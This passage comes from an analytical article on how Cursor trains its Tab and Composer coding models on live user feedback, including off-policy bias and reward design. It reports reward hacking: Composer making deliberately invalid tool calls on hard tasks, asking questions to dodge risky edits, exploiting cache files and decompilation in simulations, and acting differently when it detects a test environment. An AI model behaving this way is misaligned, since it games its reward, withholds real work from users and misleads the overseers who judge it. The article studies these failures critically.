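B appears so often in the log that its rewards add up to more than the better suggestion's. This flips the sign, so training would make the better suggestion rarer.

Inverse-propensity weighting, as in the Bing experiment, would correct the bias in this example. It works badly for long outputs because a language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and the weight multiplies together a factor for each token. If the new version makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000.

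Cursor therefore collects new data after each update. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. For Composer, the full cycle takes five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from live sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before release, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. Jackson and colleagues say this keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, and that training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

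In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, calls live training "pretty inefficient", with processors idle for long stretches. Each real request also gets only one attempt, so a low reward may mean a poor attempt or a hard request, and only large batches average this out. In a simulated environment, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing those attempts shows which were good for a task of that difficulty.

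Live training also allows less exploration than simulation, because a strange attempt spoils somebody's work instead of just wasting some computing time. Cassano adds that live training can't create a model from scratch, since nobody would use a bad model for long enough to provide the feedback.

Training on fresh data removes the mismatch between the model that acted and the model being trained, but it does not change the reward. If the reward is faulty or some outcomes are never logged, an accurate gradient still moves the model toward the wrong goal. Jackson and colleagues report two such cases with Composer.

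### Broken tool calls

Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A discarded example adds nothing to the gradient, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0, which is what Tab gets for making no suggestion. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and Composer gets 500 easy requests, of which it can solve 80%, and 500 hard ones, of which it can solve 20%. A proper attempt at a hard request earns −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts rarer and broken calls more common. On easy requests the average is +0.6, so broken calls disappear. If a broken call ends the attempt, the success rate in the log eventually rises from 50% to 80% because the hard requests no longer appear in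 it, while the number of requests actually solved falls from 500 to 400.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. The penalty must be large enough to make a broken call worse than an honest attempt. In the example, an honest attempt earns −0.6, so a penalty of 1 is enough but a penalty of 0.5 is not. Cursor could do this because it already had records of the broken calls, whereas a lender has no record of what a rejected applicant would have done.

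With its next model, Cursor faced a related choice about whether to discard attempts that exceed the maximum length, as some developers do. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a study in which discarding them made outputs lengthen too quickly, as one would expect if a model can avoid a bad score by running over the limit. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong attempts, and it kept them in.

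### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit lowered the reward, but a clarifying question contained no code to judge, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fall "precipitously" if this is left unchecked.

If a good edit earns a reward of 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, a model should ask whenever its chance of a good edit is below 50%. With these rewards alone, editing would stop declining once the model did so. Cursor attributes the continuing decline to a quirk in its reward function but doesn't describe the quirk. Training may have compared each edit with the average edit and treated questions as neutral. Suppose the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The average is 50%, so questions replace every edit below that. The remaining edits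 succeed 75% of the time on average, so an edit with a 70% chance is now below average. As this repeats, the share of requests that get an edit falls from 100% to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%.

Here the example stayed in the data, but the edit Composer might have made was missing. Cursor noticed the trend by monitoring how often the model edited, and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. It couldn't penalise every question, because some requests are ambiguous and asking is right. Composer 2's tests therefore include ambiguous requests, as well as questions the model should answer without changing the code. *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, notes that users differ in how much they want an agent to check with them, so no single rate of asking will suit everybody.

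### What the A/B test leaves open

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported these changes from live training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but they are Cursor's own, and it published them without margins of error or the number of users. They may also overlap with what training rewarded. Cursor says the reward comes from users' responses but doesn't give its formula. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same weakness.

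These measures could also improve because the model edits less often. If persistence is a share of the edits made, a model will raise it by skipping its riskiest edits. In the even-spread example, asking a question instead of editing in the riskiest half of cases lifts the success rate of edits from 50% to 75% with no gain in skill. A short question may also arrive sooner than an edit and draw fewer complaints. Cursor says it stabilised the editing rate, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the published results don't include that rate.

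### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more ways to game its reward, since it can exploit any flaw in the data collection or scoring. But they argue that gaming is harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score. Each attempt at gaming therefore "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

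That last condition is in doubt, because in both of Composer's failures the reward did not capture what users wanted. The model's score did not suffer while the flaw remained. Broken calls may well have annoyed users, but if Cursor discarded those examples, the training data did not reflect that annoyance. Engineers noticed the questions because they were monitoring the editing rate, which was not part of the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken calls.

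Monitoring has caught gaming in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools. The contrast with live training is therefore too weak to support the argument. Training on real users still has one clear advantage, because Cassano says that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production.

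Users can object only to failures they can see. *Learning through Discernment* tested this with small language models that did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased those users. In an online shop, where users knew whether they had got the right product, the best version of the method kept four of five models close to the level reached by training on true outcomes for two weeks. In a customer-service test, customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The method interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

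Code falls somewhere between these two. A programmer soon notices that a program won't start, but may not notice a security hole for months, and until then the edit that introduced it counts as having persisted. I would not assume the small models' results hold for a model of Composer's size.

Cursor has far more data than the experiment did, and it tests every version before release. But the experiment ran longer than most, and its best version declined even with clean training data. By day 60 that version was no better than a model that judged its own work, because too few attempts passed its filter.

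### Live training in 2026

The later reports focus mostly on simulation. Composer 2, released in March 2026, learned mainly from simulated coding sessions with several attempts per task, and Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cassano said after Composer 2's release that Cursor was still updating the model from live use every few hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which describe models it has since built with SpaceXAI, don't mention these updates, so it is unclear whether they continue.

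Users' behaviour still affects training by slower routes. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of developers working with AI agents. Earlier models therefore presumably produced some of that data. Robinson describes another route, in which engineers use complaints and thumbs ratings to find a model's weaknesses, then build tests and training tasks that target them. Users' reactions then influence which tasks the model trains on but aren't used to score its answers.

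Outside Cursor, Tencent's completion model is the clearest commercial example, and others are still research. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) rebuilt Cursor Tab's method with open software, counting a suggestion as rejected if nobody pressed the Tab key within ten seconds. The project had too few real users, so an AI judge supplied the scores, which rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents in the background on users' replies and corrections. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses logged conversations to train a model towards the answer it would have given had it already seen the user's next message.

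Most of Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for half a day gets feedback far less often. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. Cassano expects the training cycle to lengthen again. Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which step was at fault. One invalid tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so a penalty on the outcome alone would barely discourage it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act without the hint as it did with it.
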